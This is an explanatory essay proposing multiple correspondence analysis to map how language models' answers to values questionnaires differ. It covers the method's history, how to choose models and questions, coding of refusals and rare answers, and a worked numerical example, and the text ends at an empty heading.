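# Mapping the values of many AI models with correspondence analysis

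## What correspondence analysis does and why apply it to models' values

Multiple correspondence analysis (MCA) is a statistical method that turns a table of answers to multiple-choice questions into a map. Respondents who gave similar answers appear close together, as do answers that the same respondents tended to choose. The mathematician Jean-Paul Benzécri and his colleagues developed MCA in France from the 1960s on, and it is best known from the work of the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who used it to map French tastes. Researchers have also applied it to institutions and countries, and it would work the same way on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, if each model answered the same questionnaire.

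Here, "values" means patterns in a model's answers to questions about what is good, important or permissible, such as whether divorce is ever justifiable. If a model keeps giving permissive answers to related questions, we can map that pattern without making any claim about the model's inner states. *Values in the Wild* (2025), by Huang, Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, defines values similarly, as "normative considerations stated or demonstrated in model responses", and reports 3,307 values extracted from hundreds of thousands of real conversations with Claude. A questionnaire captures far less variety, but its answers are comparable because every model is asked the same questions.

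### How the map works

Julien Duval's *Multiple Correspondence Analysis* (Politika, 2017) explains the geometry with a simple example. For several French occupational groups, Duval takes the share who own their homes and the share who went to the theatre in the past year, and plots each group as a point. The total variance of this cloud of points is 397.4. Projecting every point at a right angle onto a straight line through the middle of the cloud preserves some of that variance, and the amount depends on the line's angle. A horizontal line, which reflects only home ownership, preserves 143.9. The first axis is the line that preserves the most, which here is 304.7, or 77% of the total, at an angle of about 61 degrees. Manual workers lie at one end of it and business heads and managers at the other, and a group's position on it summarizes both figures. The second axis runs at right angles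 to the first and captures the remaining variance. With more than two figures per group, the cloud has more dimensions, but the procedure is the same.

This is principal component analysis (PCA), an older method for numerical data. MCA extends it to answers that are not numbers. Each possible answer, or category, gets a column with a 1 for every respondent who chose it and a 0 for everyone else. Duval's example is the French government of January 2016, with 33 ministers and five characteristics (sex, age group, education, declared assets, and mentions in *Le Monde* before François Hollande became president) that make 14 categories in all. The analysis yields nine axes, and the first two account for 44% of the spread, called inertia. The first axis separates young ministers with modest assets and few press mentions from older, richer and better-known ones, a dimension of seniority that nobody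 had specified beforehand.

The map places respondents solely by their answers, so Laurent Fabius and Michel Sapin, who have the same five characteristics, share a single point. Closeness between two categories indicates only a tendency. "Under 45" and "assets below €200,000" are neighbours, yet three of the eight youngest ministers declared more than that. Rare categories have more weight than common ones, so an unusual answer moves a respondent away from the centre. A category near the centre, as "man" and "woman" both are here, separates the respondents only weakly.

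The questions used to build the map are called active questions. An analyst can then add other respondents or characteristics as supplementary points, which don't alter the map. Duval adds Hollande this way, and his point falls exactly on those of Fabius and Sapin. An analyst can also use supplementary points to test whether an outside characteristic is related to the differences on the map. In *Contextualizing Geometric Data Analysis and Related Data Analytics*, Murtagh and Farid (2017) used a survey of 7,403 adults in England, with 14 questions about symptoms of mental disorder as active and nine social characteristics, such as age, education and region, as supplementary. The social characteristics fell close to the centre, so they explained little of how symptoms differed between people.

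### From Benzécri to Bourdieu

Benzécri believed that "the model needs to follow the data, not the other way round". Statisticians of the time started with a probabilistic model, full of assumptions that real data seldom met, and then tested it. The computers of the 1960s made the calculations Benzécri needed possible for large tables, and a school formed in Paris around what is now called geometric data analysis, the study of data tables as clouds of points. Young statisticians who trained there brought correspondence analysis to French government agencies and research centres, and some of them helped sociologists adopt it. Bourdieu, who knew Benzécri from the École Normale Supérieure, began publishing correspondence analyses in 1976.

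The best-known examples are in *Distinction* (1979), Bourdieu's book on the social roots of taste. Its main survey covered the tastes and habits of 1,217 people in two waves, in 1963 and 1967–68. According to *The Geometric Analysis of Questionnaires* (Rouanet, Ackermann and Le Roux, 2000), the book presents two analyses of the answers, one of the upper class and one of the middle class. The active questions concerned lifestyle. Bourdieu added age, father's occupation, education and income afterwards as supplementary points, to "give its full strength" to the argument that differences in taste follow social status. Presumably he reasoned that income's alignment with taste counted as evidence because income had not been used to draw the map, which would have made some alignment unsurprising.

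In *Distinction*, Bourdieu used correspondence analysis, a close relative of MCA, which became his group's standard tool only from the late 1970s. He composed the much-reproduced diagram of occupations and tastes across French society himself, drawing inspiration from the method but not taking the diagram directly from the output of either technique. Its general shape has still held up well. Atkinson (2021), in *The social space and misrecognition in 21st century France*, used geometric data analysis of later survey data to build a model of French class positions and found a structure remarkably similar to Bourdieu's.

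Correspondence analysis appealed to Bourdieu because it fit his theory of society. He called it "a procedure that 'thinks' in relations". For Bourdieu, a field is an arena such as publishing or academia in which people and institutions struggle over capital: money, credentials, connections, prestige. A position in a field gets its meaning from its relation to the other positions, much as "middlebrow" means something only between highbrow and lowbrow. "Social space" is the same idea applied to a whole society, and its two main dimensions are how much capital people have and whether it is mostly economic or mostly cultural. Regression, the usual tool of quantitative sociology, isolates the effect of one variable on another, and Bourdieu thought this hid the system of relations that gave each variable its force.

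### What carries over to language models

According to a separate Politika entry on Bourdieu's theory, agents in a field have positions by comparison with one another, whether or not they ever interact. Models can therefore have positions too, even if they never interact. Because these positions are relative, a model at the permissive end of an axis is permissive compared with the other models in the table, and a different selection of models would move the centre.

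Another advantage of correspondence analysis is that it takes its axes from the answers, whereas most political tests fix them in advance. *8values*, a popular online quiz, scores everyone on four scales (economic, diplomatic, government and society). *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) places seven models on these scales under various instructions, and all of them stay near the centre of the diplomatic scale. When the instructions assigned each model a persona for each corner of the political plane, six of the seven came closer to the left-liberal and right-authoritarian corners than to the two mixed ones. Two of the quiz's scales are therefore partly correlated in these models. Correspondence analysis could show that correlation as a single dimension, and would give a lower rank to a scale on which models barely differ.

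MCA can also keep refusals, by treating "declined" as one more category with its own place on the map. Methods that need a number in every cell have trouble when a language model declines to answer a value question. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares models with respondents to the European Social Survey, excludes from its main analysis any question that at least one model refused completely. Two of the excluded questions asked respondents to place themselves on the left-right scale and to say how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work. These were also the two questions that people most often left unanswered, so the exclusion removes some of the most sensitive material in the survey.

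Bourdieu's theory of why positions exist does not apply to language models. Bourdieu and Wacquant insisted in *An Invitation to Reflexive Sociology* (1992) that field, capital and habitus (a person's lasting dispositions, formed by social position) can be defined only within the theoretical system they form together. Language models own no capital and do not compete for it. Their developers compete for customers, money and reputation, and that competition may affect how the models answer, but this would be a hypothesis about companies, to be tested with evidence about companies. There is also no reason to expect Bourdieu's axes. The first axis in his studies nearly always measured the volume of capital because his tables consisted of indicators of capital, which a table of models' answers about values does not contain.

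The lifestyle maps in *Distinction* are the better precedent, because Bourdieu built them from people's answers and added social position afterwards. For models, the characteristics to add afterwards would be the developer, country of origin, size, release date and kind of training. It would also be worth copying the outlines Bourdieu drew on the upper-class map around the members of an occupation, such as university professors, instead of marking only their average. He drew no outline around executives, because they were scattered over the whole plane. An average point for them would have suggested a typical position that hardly anyone held, and the average of a developer's models could mislead in the same way.

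### The questions and the existing work

Such a map would first show the dimensions along which models differ. A review of the field, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), reports that models have different value orientations but generally lean towards Western liberal values and towards self-expression over survival. The contrast between self-expression and survival comes from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. MCA places the average respondent at the centre of the map and measures deviations from it, so a lean that all models share does not appear, and the axes show only how the models differ. The map would have to include human respondents to show the shared lean.

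It is harder to tell whether those dimensions are stable, because a model's answers depend on how one obtains them. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) asked models World Values Survey questions in three languages. The results changed significantly depending on whether the model reasoned in writing before answering and whether the software chose the most likely answer each time or sampled answers according to their probability. Strictly speaking, each respondent is therefore a model combined with a method of getting answers, and the choice of questions may matter as much as the method.

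Correspondence analysis could also show how fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on selected examples or feedback, moves a model across the map. Murtagh and Farid describe a medical study that used a similar approach. It took six measurements of how people walk from 45 healthy subjects, and from 15 patients with Parkinson's disease before and after drug treatment. The researchers computed the axes from the healthy subjects alone (by PCA, since the data were numerical) and read them as "performance" and "style". They then added each patient as two supplementary points, one from before treatment and one from after, so the treatment's effect appeared as a movement along axes that the patients' data had not influenced. A model could be plotted the same way before and after fine-tuning, on axes computed from other models.

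As of December 2026, there appears to be no published MCA with many language models as the respondents, but several studies have mapped many models by other methods. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) treats each pairing of a model with a prompting language as a respondent, averages its moral assessments of political figures under 61 tags, and draws a PCA map in which the Arabic-oriented models Jais and Silma occupy one edge. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) applies PCA to answers about moral concerns such as loyalty, fairness and sanctity. Models from the same provider cluster there, most visibly OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 Turbo. These maps suggest that models' values differ in structured ways. But PCA needs numbers, and the 2024 map relies on converting a rating scale into equally spaced values. This treats every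 step on the scale as equal, an assumption MCA does not make.

Published studies that combine MCA with language models do not use the models as the rows of the table. *Event Memory and Narrative Dynamics* (2026) applies MCA to events from interviews with people, within a framework built on language models. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from Bourdieu and have three models answer questions about music while playing the roles of 9,249 Americans, but they compare tables of associations between genres and do not run an MCA on the models.

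The most closely related study is *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, by Lam, Voo and Ma (2026). They gave one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the personal details of 2,012 Singaporeans who had taken part in the World Values Survey, and had it answer 8 questions on immigration and 19 on ethics in each person's place, 30 times over. They then ran separate MCAs on the real and imitated answers and measured how far the two maps differed in shape, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no correspondence). The distance was 0.47 or 0.61 for immigration, depending on the prompt, and about 0.75 for ethics. Randomly resampling the real respondents gave a distance of at most 0.0004. The maps revealed a failure that was not apparent from the model's average answers, which were a tolerable 0.4 or so standard deviations from the human ones.

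The result concerns how well one model imitates people, so it doesn't show how models differ when they answer for themselves. On 11 of the 19 ethics questions, every imitated Singaporean gave the same answer, which means those questions can't distinguish between them. The same could happen with a questionnaire for many models. If all of them condemn theft and bribery, those questions add nothing to the map, and its axes depend entirely on the questions where the models disagree.

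## Choosing the models and questions and coding the answers

A map of models' values depends on which models the analyst includes, which questions they answer, and how the analyst collects and codes the answers. MCA gives more weight to differences that involve rare answers. According to the *Note on Multiple Correspondence Analysis (MCA)*, when two respondents answer a question differently, that question contributes 1/f + 1/f′ to the squared distance between them, where f and f′ are the shares of respondents who chose each answer. The overall squared distance is the average of these contributions over all questions. Adding ten similar models to the table changes the shares, which changes the distances between all the other models.

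### Which models count as respondents

Surveys of people can usually treat respondents as independent, but language models descend from one another. Developers release successive versions, and outsiders fine-tune open models, merge them, or train new ones on their outputs (distillation). *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), which uses ancestry to predict models' performance, lists 143 models in the family of Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. A careless sample of open models could consist largely of related models.

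Models from the same family tend to answer alike. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares models by how often they give each possible one-token answer. Among 163 models with at least one relative in the sample, 59.5% were most similar to a model from their own documented family, against 18.4% expected by chance. But this resemblance is local, and dividing the whole sample into 19 clusters hardly recovered the families. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Members of a family shared particular rare answers more often than their general tendencies predicted, although no single pair of models stood out. This kind of resemblance is a problem for MCA, which gives rare answers the most weight.

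A developer's name is not enough to define a family. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examines two Qwen-based models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on outputs of its R1 model, and twelve models that other groups made by training those two further. All fourteen derive from Qwen models and still showed R1's influence on both sets of test prompts. Another model in the paper learned partly from responses by OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

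Including too many models from one family can create an axis. Suppose every Qwen derivative in a sample gives the same pair of answers to two unrelated questions, and 30% of the other models give each of those answers, independently. The two answers correlate at 0.54 if the derivatives make up half the sample, but at only 0.19 if they make up a tenth. MCA builds its axes from such associations, so the larger group could produce a leading dimension that mostly reflects how popular Qwen is with people who fine-tune models.

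Keeping one model per family removes most of this problem, but it discards real differences within families. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models and scored each model on the main dimension of difference, which ran from −10.34 to 8.05. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54, so no single model could have represented Google. Keeping one model per family may also leave only 15 or 20 rows, few enough for one unusual model to strongly affect the direction of an axis.

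A better default is to give each family the same total weight and divide it among its members. Le Roux (2023), in *Geometric Data Analysis*, includes the respondents' weights among the choices an analyst makes in any MCA, and the R function *speMCA* accepts a weight for each row. The shares f then become weighted shares. If the Qwen derivatives are half the models but one of ten equally weighted families, they carry a tenth of the total weight, and the correlation in the example falls to 0.19 without removing any model from the map. Linguists have a similar problem with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) handles it with statistical models that give each language one component shared with its family and one of its own. MCA has no such components, and weighting is the nearest simple substitute.

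A family of models that gives answers no other model gives can still get its own axis, however little weight it has, because those answers correlate perfectly with each other. This case has to be handled when coding the answers.

Weighting all models equally makes sense if the aim is to describe a catalogue as users find it, and it is also a useful check. Parikh ranked models by how unusual their answers were, and the ranking hardly changed when each model's own family was left out of the comparison (a rank correlation of 0.993). This is reassuring, but related models probably affect the axes of a map more than they affect a ranking against the pooled answers of a hundred models.

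Third-party fine-tunes, distilled models, models tuned to play a persona and extreme outliers are best added as supplementary points. Microsoft's Phi-4 was one such outlier in Parikh's census, where 32% of its answers were ones no other model gave.

### Which questions to ask

The number of answer options determines how much a question can influence the map. A respondent's entries for one question always add up to 1, so a question with K options has K − 1 independent directions. Its share of the total inertia is K − 1 divided by the sum of K − 1 over all questions. In Le Roux's example, 1,215 people in a British survey chose their favourite kind of television programme, film, art and restaurant from 8, 8, 7 and 6 options respectively. The four questions' shares are 28%, 28%, 24% and 20%, which is reasonably even.

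A values questionnaire can easily be much less balanced. If an analyst combines ten questions on a 1-to-10 scale with ten yes/no questions, the ten-point questions hold 90% of the inertia, because each has nine directions and each yes/no question has one. Grouping the ten-point answers into three categories reduces their share to two thirds. The *Note on Multiple Correspondence Analysis (MCA)* recommends that all questions have similar numbers of categories and that all themes make contributions of the same order of magnitude. The analyst can check the themes by adding up K − 1 over the questions in each. A set with twenty questions about sexual morality and four about the economy will probably produce a first axis about sexual morality.

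Topics that contribute roughly equally to the total inertia can still contribute unequally to individual axes. In Le Roux's survey, film accounts for 28% of the total inertia but 35% of the first axis, while restaurants account for 20% of the total and 15% of the first axis. We can read this as a finding about British tastes only because the topics' shares of the total were roughly equal.

Four existing questionnaires are obvious candidates. The World Values Survey has the broadest content. *Exploring Large Language Models on Cross-Cultural Values in Connection with Training Methodology* (2024) turned 209 of its questions into multiple-choice items with three to nine options. Libovický kept 143 after removing those about income, health and personal experience and those missing from any of three language versions. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures the ten basic values in psychologist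 Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, tradition and benevolence. OpinionQA, from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), consists of American opinion polls by the Pew Research Center. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses realistic requests for help or advice.

| Questionnaire | Content | Format | Likely exposure in training |
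|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, as adapted by Libovický | Religion, family, politics, morality and other topics, asked in many countries | 143 questions, mostly on scales from 1 to 10 | High: questions and results are public |
| PVQ-21, as used by Han and colleagues | Ten Schwartz values | 21 items, six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me" | High: a standard psychological test |
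| OpinionQA, by Santurkar and colleagues | US public opinion in 23 broad topic groups | 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls, in English | High: published polls, and a public dataset since 2023 |
| Value Portrait, by Han and colleagues | 104 requests from chatbot users, Reddit and an advice column, each with five possible replies | 520 replies rated on the six-point PVQ scale | Lower for models older than 2025, but the source material was public |

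The World Values Survey is the best base for a first map because it covers many themes on which people disagree, and its latest wave has about 95,000 human respondents for comparison. However, it needs adapting. Libovický replaced "your life" with "human life" in some questions to reduce refusals, and such changes make comparison with the human answers less exact.

The PVQ is short and based on a clear theory, but all its items share one response scale, so a model that tends to answer "like me" would do so throughout. It works better as a supplement. OpinionQA has plenty of questions, but they concern American issues, and several polls overlap, so a random draw could easily over-represent a topic such as guns. In Value Portrait, the five replies to each request are closely related items. GPT-4o also wrote all the replies, so OpenAI's models may rate them more favorably. Its realistic material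 is most useful for checking a map against questions written for models.

Han and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that widely used psychological tests are probably in models' training data, so models may reproduce memorised answers. In MCA this matters mainly when only some models have learned the standard answers, because the map may then show a difference in memory as a difference in values. If every model has learned the same answer to a question, that question doesn't separate them. One remedy is to reword a few questions from each theme and check whether the models stay in the same positions on the map.

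### How to collect the answers

Each question should go to the model in a new conversation. Plisiecki and colleagues did this, repeating the instructions and response scale with each question. Libovický put the whole questionnaire into a single conversation, which suited a study of consistency between answers. This is risky for a map because a model can adjust later answers to match earlier ones, and the resulting correlations would look like a structure of values.

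One answer per question is not enough, since a model may answer differently the next time. Of the 25 earlier studies in Libovický's overview, seven drew a single sampled answer, three used only the answer formed by always picking the most likely next word, and four drew 100. Libovický recommends dozens. Thirty answers are enough for most purposes. If a model chooses an option half the time, the standard error of that option's estimated share is 0.18 with 8 answers and 0.09 with 30. Santurkar and colleagues avoided sampling by reading the probability the model assigned to each answer letter. Where a provider reveals those probabilities, this takes fewer queries, but it measures the model's immediate answer, not what it would choose after reasoning.

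Repeated answers from the same model do not add respondents. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses by putting the same 350 prompts to eight model variants under three conditions. Because responses to the same prompt resembled one another, they carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. The same reasoning applies to 30 answers from one model. Entering them as 30 rows would also be misleading because, when each question is asked in a separate conversation, nothing connects a model's fifth answer about divorce to its fifth answer about taxes. Each row would be an arbitrary combination of answers.

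The order of the options needs to vary, because some models favour a position or a letter. Han and colleagues used six prompts, three of which reversed the options of the other three. For an ordered scale, reversing is better than shuffling, which makes the scale hard to follow. If the options have no natural order, one can rotate the list so that each option appears equally often in each position. If a model always picks the first option on an agreement scale, reversing the scale in half the requests will split its answers evenly between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree". A model with unstable views could show the same split, so the record should include the order used for every answer.

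The record should also include the exact model version, date, hosting service, system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation), temperature (how random the sampling is) and reasoning setting. Parikh notes that some providers don't use the temperature requested. Parikh used no system prompt, which is a sensible default, although commercial chatbots usually have one. A model run at two reasoning settings counts as two respondents in the same family. It also helps to collect the answers quickly, before models are withdrawn. Parikh's design called for 80,640 answers, but 1,932 requests were never sent, most of them for models withdrawn before the list of questions grew.

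### The most frequent answer or all of them

Ordinary MCA needs exactly one answer per question, so a model's thirty answers to a question must be reduced to one entry or a set of fractions. The simplest solution is to keep the most frequent answer. This is easy to explain and works with any software, but it exaggerates small differences when answers are almost evenly split. For example, if the only options for divorce are "justifiable" and "not justifiable", a model with 16 "justifiable" answers out of 30 and a model with 14 get opposite codes.

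Fuzzy coding keeps the proportions of a model's answers. If a model answers "sometimes justifiable" 18 times, "never" 9 times and declines 3 times, its entries are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 instead of 1, 0 and 0. Aşan and Greenacre show in *Biplots of fuzzy coded data* that the same algorithm works on such a table as long as the entries for each question add up to 1. A model's point then lies at the weighted average of the positions of its answers, apart from a rescaling of the axes. The two models with 16 and 14 answers now differ by 2/30 on each option instead of 1, so with the same category frequencies, the squared distance between them on that question is 1/225 of what it was.

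Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, argue for using the whole distribution of each model's answers. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and found that some models' answers varied much more than others', and reducing each model to one typical answer would hide this difference. Their measure of dispersion is 0.065 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.480 for Claude Opus 4.6.

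Fuzzy coding makes inconsistency part of a model's position. A model whose answers vary on every question moves towards the centre, where it may sit next to one that consistently gives common answers. Sampling settings can also change a model's position. Many of the most unusual models in Parikh's census moved closer to the common answers when the software always chose the most likely next word, so they had stood out largely because their answers varied. If such models stand out on the fuzzy map but not on a map of most frequent answers, the reason is probably randomness. Fuzzy coding is still better for the main analysis because it doesn't turn tiny differences into opposite answers, and the most frequent answers make a good check.

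Aşan and Greenacre developed their version of fuzzy coding for continuous measurements, and it suits ten-point scales. It sets "low", "middle" and "high" at 1, 5.5 and 10 and divides each score between the two nearest, so a 4 becomes one third low and two thirds middle. Hard boundaries at 1–3, 4–7 and 8–10 would treat a 3 and a 4 as being as different as a 1 and a 7. The analyst fuzzy-codes each of the thirty answers and then averages the results.

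### Refusals and failed answers

*Handling Missing Values with Regularized Iterative Multiple Correspondence Analysis* (Josse, Chavent and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes empty cells that are "really missing", where the respondent would have chosen one of the options, from those where the gap has a meaning of its own. An answer lost to a connection error or an unreadable reply is really missing, and the remedy is to ask the model again. If the model says it won't take a position on abortion, that is an answer and should have its own category.

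Whether missing answers are coded as a category or made passive has a large effect on the map. In simulations, Josse and colleagues deleted 10% of the answers in a weakly structured table, concentrating the gaps on certain respondents and questions, and compared the resulting maps with the original. On a scale where 1 means the same configuration, the median was 0.46 when the gaps were a category and 0.91 when they were passive, so that they no longer contributed to distances. The gaps in this test were really missing answers, so treating them as a shared opinion was bound to mislead. When models deliberately refuse to answer, passive coding could be the misleading choice, because it discards something the models have in common.

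Refusals can dominate a map even when they are meaningful. In *Multiple Correspondence Analysis of Subsets of Response Categories*, Greenacre and Pardo analysed the answers of 3,291 Germans to eleven questions, mostly about women and work. The non-response categories clustered together, far from the substantive answers, and distorted the main plane. Dropping everyone with a non-response would have removed 812 people, a quarter of the sample. Greenacre and Pardo instead analysed only the substantive categories while keeping the weights and distances of the full table, which has the same effect as making the non-responses passive.

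Dropping respondents with missing answers can be worse when the respondents are models. Plisiecki and colleagues treated unusable replies as missing, and under neutral instructions about 7% of the records had no numeric answer. Only two of the 50 models answered every item on one questionnaire about coping with stress. Estimating the missing answers is not a good idea either. Josse and colleagues' method fills gaps using the associations between questions and performed well in their tests, but if applied to a refusal, it would assign the model an opinion it did not express.

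It is therefore best to draw two maps, one with "declined" as an active category and one with it passive. If an axis disappears in the second map, it mostly reflected declining. Passive coding also tends to move models that often decline towards the centre, which makes them look moderate. According to RDocumentation, *speMCA* makes blank cells passive automatically, so an analyst who stores refusals as blanks makes them passive without noticing.

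### Rare answers

The squared distance from the centre of the map to a category is 1/f − 1, where f is the share of models that give that answer. In a table of 60 equally weighted models, the squared distance is 1 for an answer that half of them give, 19 for an answer from three models, and 59 for an answer from a single model. One unusual answer can therefore strongly influence an axis. The usual rule is to merge categories with a share below 5% into a neighbouring category, or to make them passive where no neighbour makes sense. *GDA tutorial* treats non-responses from between 3 and 15 of 2,000 people as passive, and keeps all the respondents.

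The threshold is a rule of thumb, and Le Roux kept Renaissance art as an active category with 4.5% of the choices. Merging categories removes differences of degree. Greenacre and Pardo combined "strongly agree" with "agree somewhat" to simplify their presentation, but if models mostly agree about an issue and differ only in how strongly, merging those answers would hide that difference.

With twelve equally weighted families, each has 8.3% of the total weight, so an answer that only one family gives can still pass the 5% test. An active category should therefore also have support from at least two families, and preferably three. This rule will make a truly distinctive family look more ordinary, so the answers it removes are worth listing.

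In a fuzzy table, f is an answer's average share over all models. An answer that every model gives 4% of the time has the same f as one that 4% of the models always give and the rest never give, but only the second distinguishes between models. Before merging a rare category, one should therefore check how much its share varies between models.

### A specification to start from

A first study could follow these steps:

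1. Choose about 60 models from at least 12 families, defining a family by its original base model. Give each family equal total weight. Add distilled models, outside fine-tunes and persona models as supplementary points.
2. Take 30 World Values Survey questions, five from each of six themes, and drop any that all the models answer alike in a pilot. Group the answers into three categories per question.
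3. Ask each question 30 times in separate conversations, with no system prompt and with half the requests in reversed order. This takes 54,000 requests for 60 models. Keep every reply and all the settings.
4. Ask again after technical failures. Code explicit refusals as "declined".
5. Enter the share of each answer as a fraction. Merge categories whose weighted share is below 5%, and make passive any that only one family uses.
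6. Repeat the analysis with the most frequent answers, with refusals passive, and with all models weighted equally.

Chessel and Dufour's function *dudi.fca*, in another R package, ade4, handles the fractional table. *speMCA* requires one answer per question, so it suits the version with the most frequent answers. It is best to fix the themes, category boundaries and merging rules before looking at the first map, because it is easy to find reasons afterwards for the coding that gives the neatest axes.

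## Computing the map step by step

MCA takes only a few lines of code, and an example small enough to check by hand shows what each line does. Suppose ten models respond to three questions by agreeing (A), disagreeing (D) or refusing to answer (R). Four models agree with all three (AAA) and four disagree with all three (DDD). One refuses the first two and agrees with the third (RRA), and the last refuses the first two and disagrees with the third (RRD). All ten have equal weight.

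The indicator matrix has one row per model and one column per answer. Models with the same answers have the same row, so four rows are enough to show it:

| Answers | Number of models | 1A | 1D | 1R | 2A | 2D | 2R | 3A | 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DDD | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| RRA | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
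| RRD | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of models (f) | | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No model declined to answer the third question, so it has only two categories. In total, there are K = 8 categories, Q = 3 questions and n = 10 models.

### Distances and total inertia

The squared distance between two models is, as before, the sum of 1/f + 1/f′ over the questions they answer differently, divided by Q. Between AAA and DDD, the first two questions each add 1/0.4 + 1/0.4 = 5 and the third adds 1/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 4, so the squared distance is 14/3, or about 4.67. Between AAA and RRA, the first two questions each add 1/0.4 + 1/0.2 = 7.5 and the third adds nothing, so the squared distance is 15/3 = 5. Although RRA shares an answer with AAA and DDD shares none, RRA is farther from AAA because declining is the rarest answer to the first two questions.

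By Le Roux's formula, a respondent's squared distance from the centre of the map is the average of 1/f over its answers, minus 1. This is 4/3 for the models that answered everything and 3 for the two decliners. The average over all ten models is 5/3, or 1.667, which is the total inertia. Total inertia also always equals K/Q − 1, here 8/3 − 1, so it can be calculated without the distances.

The shortcut shows that total inertia doesn't depend on how the models answered, as long as at least one model chose each category. A questionnaire with three options per question has a total inertia of 2 whether the answers follow a strict pattern or are random. Total inertia therefore doesn't measure how much the models disagree. A pattern in the answers shows up only in how unevenly the inertia is spread across the axes.

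A question that every model answers alike still counts towards Q, so it shrinks the map without changing its shape. Lam and colleagues kept such questions in their analysis of imitated Singaporeans. Because 11 of the 19 ethics questions drew only one answer, the total inertia was 8/19 of what the other eight would have given alone. They rescaled the maps before comparing them, so this shrinkage can't explain the mismatch they found with the real survey.

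### Finding the axes

With the indicator matrix in hand, the rest of the calculation has four steps:

1. Divide every entry by nQ, here 30, so that the whole table adds up to 1. Call each new entry p. Each row now adds up to r = 1/n, and each column adds up to c = f/Q.
2. Replace each entry by s = (p − rc)/√(rc). The product rc is the entry we would expect if answers had nothing to do with which model gave them.
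3. Apply a singular value decomposition, a standard routine in any statistical software, to the table of s values. It returns a series of singular values in descending order. Each comes with a list of numbers u, one per model, and a list of numbers v, one per category.
4. Square each singular value to get an eigenvalue, λ. A model's coordinate on that axis is √λ × u/√r, and a category's coordinate is √λ × v/√c.

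Rare answers gain their influence in step 2. *Correspondence analysis* (2024) uses the same formula and calls the s values standardized residuals. The residual is 0.17 in column 1A for a model that agrees with question 1, and 0.33 in column 1R for a model that declines. The total inertia is the sum of all the squared residuals, so the declining model's entry adds more than three times as much to it as the agreeing model's entry.

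The singular value decomposition in step 3 breaks the table into layers, each of which becomes an axis. Each entry in a layer is the model's number times the category's number times the layer's singular value. The first layer is the best single-layer approximation of the table, and each later layer is the best single-layer approximation of what remains.

If the models have unequal weights, as they would if each family had the same total weight, step 1 instead multiplies each row by the model's weight, divides by Q, and uses the weight as r. The weights must add up to 1.

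The example has three axes:

| | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 0.953 | 0.667 | 0.047 |
| Share of total inertia | 57% | 40% | 3% |
| AAA | +1.08 | +0.41 | +0.04 |
| DDD | −1.08 | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| RRA | +0.32 | −1.63 | −0.48 |
| RRD | −0.32 | −1.63 | +0.48 |
| 1A and 2A | +1.11 | +0.50 | +0.17 |
| 1D and 2D | −1.11 | +0.50 | −0.17 |
| 1R and 2R | 0 | −2.00 | 0 |
| 3A | +0.95 | 0 | −0.31 |
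| 3D | −0.95 | 0 | +0.31 |

Axis 1 separates agreeing from disagreeing, and axis 2 separates answering from declining. The sign of each axis is arbitrary. Nenadić and Greenacre point out in *Computation of Multiple Correspondence Analysis, with code in R* that different algorithms may flip an axis without changing the interpretation.

The coordinates reproduce the distances. AAA and DDD are 2.16 apart on axis 1, 0 on axis 2 and 0.07 on axis 3, and the squares of these differences add up to 4.67, or 14/3. A map of the first two axes shows nearly all of that distance. The true squared distance between RRA and RRD is 4/3, but the first two axes show only 0.42 of it, so these two points look closer together on the map than they are.

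Contributions and quality of representation help in reading the table. A model's contribution is the share of an axis due to that model, calculated as its weight times its squared coordinate, divided by the eigenvalue. On axis 2, each decliner contributes 0.1 × 1.63²/0.667 = 40%, so two of the ten models account for 80% of the axis. For a category, the formula is the same with c as the weight, and 1R and 2R also contribute 40% each. The quality of representation measures how well an axis describes a particular point, and is the point's squared coordinate on the axis divided by its squared distance from the centre. For RRA on axis 2 it is 2.67/3, or 89%, so that axis accounts for most of what distinguishes RRA from the average model.

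The number of axes can't exceed K − Q, because the columns for each question always add up to the same value. It also can't exceed n − 1, because n points span at most n − 1 dimensions. In the example these limits are 5 and 9, but there are only three axes because the models give only four different patterns of answers, and four points span three dimensions. The first study proposed above has 60 models and 30 questions of three categories each, so K − Q is 60 and n − 1 is 59. Adding more questions to that study would not add more axes.

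### What an eigenvalue measures

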